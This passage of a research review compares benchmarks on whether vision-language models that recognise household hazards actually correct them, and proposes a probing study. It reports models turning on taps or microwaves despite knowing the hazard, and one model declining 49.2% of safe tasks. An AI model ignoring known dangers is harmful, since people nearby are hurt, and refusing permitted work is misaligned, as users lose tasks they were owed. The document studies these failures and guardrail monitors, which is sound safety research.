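| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.9 | 8.0 | 53.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 56.3 | 6.6 | 45.4 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 60.8 | 12.3 | 49.6 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 31.2 | 9.2 | 72.2 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.0 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 57.2 | 19.7 | 55.6 | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples) | 92.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 64% |

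Every model recognises far more hazards than it corrects. Both scores are lower with pictures alone, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, still the best, recognises 52.5% of hazards and corrects 33.1%.

### Why agreement falls as recognition improves

Agreement is the share of hazardous scenes where the two tests come out the same way:

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[v_k = a_k]$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the model recognises the hazard in scene $k$, and $a_k$ is 1 if the model corrects that hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues found that agreement generally falls as question-answering accuracy rises, and conclude that question-answering tests are a poor proxy for safe behaviour. Among the nine open models, agreement falls steeply, from about 72% for the two that recognise the fewest hazards to about 50% for the one that recognises the most.

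However, a scene where the model neither reports nor corrects the hazard also counts as agreement, so a model that never noticed anything would score 100%. If a model corrects nothing, its agreement is simply 100% minus its recognition score. Neither Gemma 3 4B nor Qwen2.5-VL 72B corrects any microwave hazards, so Gemma, which recognises 20.4% of them, has an agreement of 79.6%, while Qwen, which recognises 63.8%, has an agreement of 36.2%. The fall in agreement is therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated, and the two Gemini models, which correct many more hazards, do not fit the pattern.

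It is more informative to ask how many hazards a model both recognises and corrects. If $Q$ is the percentage recognised and $E$ the percentage corrected, this share is

$$B = \frac{Q + E + A - 100}{2}$$

because adding $Q$, $E$ and $A$ counts each scene with both successes three times and every other scene once. For Qwen3-VL 32B, $B$ is about 16%, so it corrects 28% of the hazards that it recognises. Models that recognise more hazards also tend to correct more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the eleven models. A question-answering score is therefore some help in ranking models, although it greatly overstates how many hazards they would correct.

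Recognising a particular hazard is a weaker predictor of whether a model corrects it. Qwen3-VL 32B corrects 28% of the hazards it recognises and 8% of those it doesn't, but most of the difference comes from the burners, which it nearly always recognises and usually turns off. Without the burners, the figures are 11% and 8%.

Models sometimes correct a hazard they didn't report. Given only pictures, Gemini 1.5-ER closed the open fridge in 93.5% of scenes but reported it as a hazard in only 5.6%. Closing the fridge is a normal step after taking food out, so the model may do it without treating the open door as dangerous. The paper's text also requires the model to give "Remove Hazard" as the action's purpose, but the scoring formula includes only the action.

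The researchers also read 162 faulty responses. In the largest group, 55 responses, the model reported a hazard when asked but ignored it when acting. In one case, the model answered that a phone in the sink was a hazard, but when it had to act in the same scene, it wrote that there were no safety hazards and turned on the tap. In another 43 responses, the model missed the hazard in both tests, and in 42 it reported the wrong hazard or one that didn't exist.

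### Stating the hazard outright

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, found that models produced much better actions when given a correct description of the hazard. They built a guardrail, a separate model that checks each action a robot proposes against a picture of the scene. It outputs whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk it involves, and what the hazard is.

The experiment used 59 simulated household tasks, each with one risky step. At that step, three policy models received the output of several guardrails and chose the robot's action. The policy models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each chosen action was then checked to see whether it matched a reference mitigation written by a person.

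| Information from the guardrail | Actions that match the reference |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk type both correct | 90.4% |
| Risk type wrong | 78.5% |
| Hazard wrong | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

Getting the hazard wrong lowers performance by 32 points, compared with 12 for the risk type. If these losses added up, getting both wrong would leave performance at 46.7%, but it actually falls to 28.4%. A policy model can apparently use one correct piece of information to make up for an error in the other. If the description of a kettle on a wet sink is vague, "electrical risk" still suggests moving the kettle, whereas "slipping risk" could lead the model to dry the floor and leave the kettle standing in water.

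These models usually choose a sensible remedy when the prompt states the hazard correctly. This doesn't show that a hazard which a probe can read from a model's internal state would have the same effect on its actions.

The 90.4% may also be too high. Choi and colleagues sorted the steps by whether the guardrail was right, and the hazards easiest to identify may also have the most obvious remedies. Giving every policy model both a correct description and a deliberately wrong one for the same step would avoid this problem. A run without any warning would also be useful, since a completely wrong warning could be worse than none.

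Models also often give incorrect warnings. When the five guardrails flagged a step, they named the right hazard only 7% to 36% of the time. On 329 real photographs, 179 of which showed a risky combination of scene and action, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 58.4% accurate and the 4-billion-parameter guardrail was 54.3% accurate. Always answering "risky" would be 54.4% accurate, and people judging a sample of the photographs were 85.6% accurate. Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms, which other VLMs also tend to give in odd but harmless scenes.

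### Current models

*EmbodiSafety*, a benchmark by Cui, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026), tested newer models on 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a sequence of pictures. The model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or proceed with precautions. In the sequence tasks, it can also try to recover from a failure or hand over to a person. In both kinds of task, it must then identify the risk and write the next action, along with any question or precautions. A decision counts as complete only if every applicable part is right.

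| Model | Response and risk, single picture | Complete decision, single picture | Response and risk, sequence | Complete decision, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.6% | 56.1% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.8% | 51.5% | 58.1% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 40.8% | 44.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.8% | 24.1% | 40.4% | 26.9% |

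The risk score is stricter than a recognition score, because a model gets credit for identifying the risk only if it also chose the right type of response. A model that notices a knife but wrongly refuses the task gets no credit. Of Claude's single-picture responses that choose the right type of response and identify the risk, about one in five still fails because of the action, question or precautions it proposes.

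How often models fail to act safely after recognising a hazard depends on what the situation requires. In the sequences, when the models had identified the response type and risk correctly, Claude never failed on tasks that called for a refusal, and Astra failed 1.9% of the time. On tasks that called for precautions, Claude failed 20.2% of the time, Astra 27.1% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 58.8%. Refusing a harmful request takes little further planning, but to carry a hot pan past a child, the model must work out what to do differently. Some of the failures on precaution tasks may be omissions rather than dangerous actions, because a model fails if it covers fewer than half of the reference precautions.

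No robot carried out these responses. The scenes come from a video generator, and GPT-5 judged the answers, agreeing with human experts on 93% to 94% of a sample. Some answers can also be inferred from the instructions alone. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-picture decisions right without the picture, compared with 50.3% with it. This kind of test also penalises caution very little, and Claude restricted or declined 49.2% of the single-picture tasks that were safe to carry out.

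### Planning, goals or attention

A general inability to plan can't fully explain the gap between recognising hazards and acting on them. In *SafetyALFRED*, Qwen3-VL 32B chose the right action on 80.7% of ordinary object-handling steps but corrected only 19.7% of hazards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, scored about 60% on both. Correcting a hazard may also be harder than carrying out the next step of a familiar routine.

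The household goal could also lead models to neglect hazards. With objects in the microwave, 55% of the wrong actions were closing it or turning it on, as the heating task requires. Models made these errors even though the prompt says "you MUST handle all safety hazards first". The same models often report the hazard in the question-answering test, which also includes the goal, so if the goal causes the unsafe actions, it does so only when the model has to pursue it.

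A third possibility is that the model doesn't consider the hazard at the moment of acting. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested this by running the safety judge first and adding its answer to the acting prompt. Judge and actor were copies of the same model, so the warning contained nothing the model couldn't have worked out itself. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 32B:

| Hazard | Recognised (%) | Corrected without warning (%) | Corrected after its own warning (%) |
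|---|---|---|---|
| Object in microwave | 75.7 | 0.7 | 71.1 |
| Object in sink | 60.4 | 1.9 | 49.1 |
| Burner left on | 99.5 | 71.2 | 43.7 |
| Open cabinet | 16.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Open fridge | 9.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Object on dirty floor | 82.4 | 24.3 | 8.1 |

For the microwave and the sink, the best explanation is that the model did not attend to the hazard. It planned the remedy with the household goal still in the prompt, but it had not brought up the hazard on its own.

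A lack of attention can't explain the results for the dirty floor or the burner, where the warning made results worse. The model nearly always recognised the burner, yet it turned the burner off less often after a warning. Across all the models, 22% of the wrong actions in burner scenes were turning off something else, which suggests they noticed a problem but chose the wrong object. For the dirty floor, a quarter of the wrong responses weren't valid actions. These errors look more like failures to turn a known hazard into the right command.

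The acting prompt is also much longer than the question-answering prompt, and length alone could hurt recognition. With a similarly long question-answering prompt, Qwen2.5-VL 32B recognised 33.9% of hazards instead of 56.3%, which is still about five times the 6.6% it corrected. Qwen3-VL 32B's recognition didn't change.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from agents that work only with text and software tools. It uses three tests built from the same 328 risky episodes. The models recognised over 98% of the risks in short summaries and 60% to 88% in full records of the episodes. When they had to continue from just before the risky action, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of episodes. Adding safety instructions raised GPT-4o's score on this last test from 9.1% to 53.6%, and having a second copy of the model check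 each action raised it to 72.3%. So part of the gap between recognising risks and acting safely in these agents is due to instructions that mention only the task.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, though. The researchers selected episodes in which agents had already acted dangerously, which made low scores on the acting test likely. Every episode was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the other two tests. The models are also old, released between 2023 and early 2025.

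### Recording probe scores, answers and actions together

None of these studies can show whether a model that ignores a hazard still encodes it while acting. To find out, a researcher would have to record probe scores, answers and actions on the same scenes. Qwen3-VL 32B would be a good model to test, because its weights are public and its gap between recognition and action is large.

The scenes should come in matched pairs, such as a spoon inside the microwave and the same spoon beside it. The model should get each picture without a text description, since a probe could otherwise detect the hazard from the text. For each scene, the researcher would ask the model about hazards in one run and for the next action in another, and save its internal states both times. As with other matched pairs, the researcher should fit the probes on some kitchens and test them on others.

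In the usual VLM, the image encoder never receives the prompt, so its output is the same whether the model is asked about a hazard or asked to act. If the image comes before the text, the language model's states at the image positions are also the same, because each position receives information only from earlier ones. A difference between asking and acting can therefore appear only at later positions, and the natural place to probe is the last one before the model starts to respond.

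| Probe when asked | Probe when acting | Action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Wrong | The hazard isn't linearly encoded at this position |
| Accurate | Near chance | Wrong | The model doesn't bring the hazard to this position when acting |
| Accurate | Accurate | Wrong | The hazard is encoded, but the model doesn't turn it into the right action |

Two more runs would help explain the last row. In one, the researcher removes the household goal and asks only for the next action that makes the kitchen safer. If the model now takes the spoon out, the goal probably interfered. In the other, the researcher keeps the goal and states the hazard correctly in the prompt. If the model still fails, it probably can't plan the remedy.

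The researcher could use the same records to test whether the probe's score or the model's answers better predict a safe action. Within each kind of hazard, the researcher could compare how often the model corrects the hazard when the probe's score is high and when it is low, then do the same for the model's answers. If different kinds of hazard were pooled, easy cases such as the burners could produce most of the correlation. If the probe predicted the actions better than the answers did, a robot builder could use it to decide when to stop the robot or add an explicit warning to its prompt.
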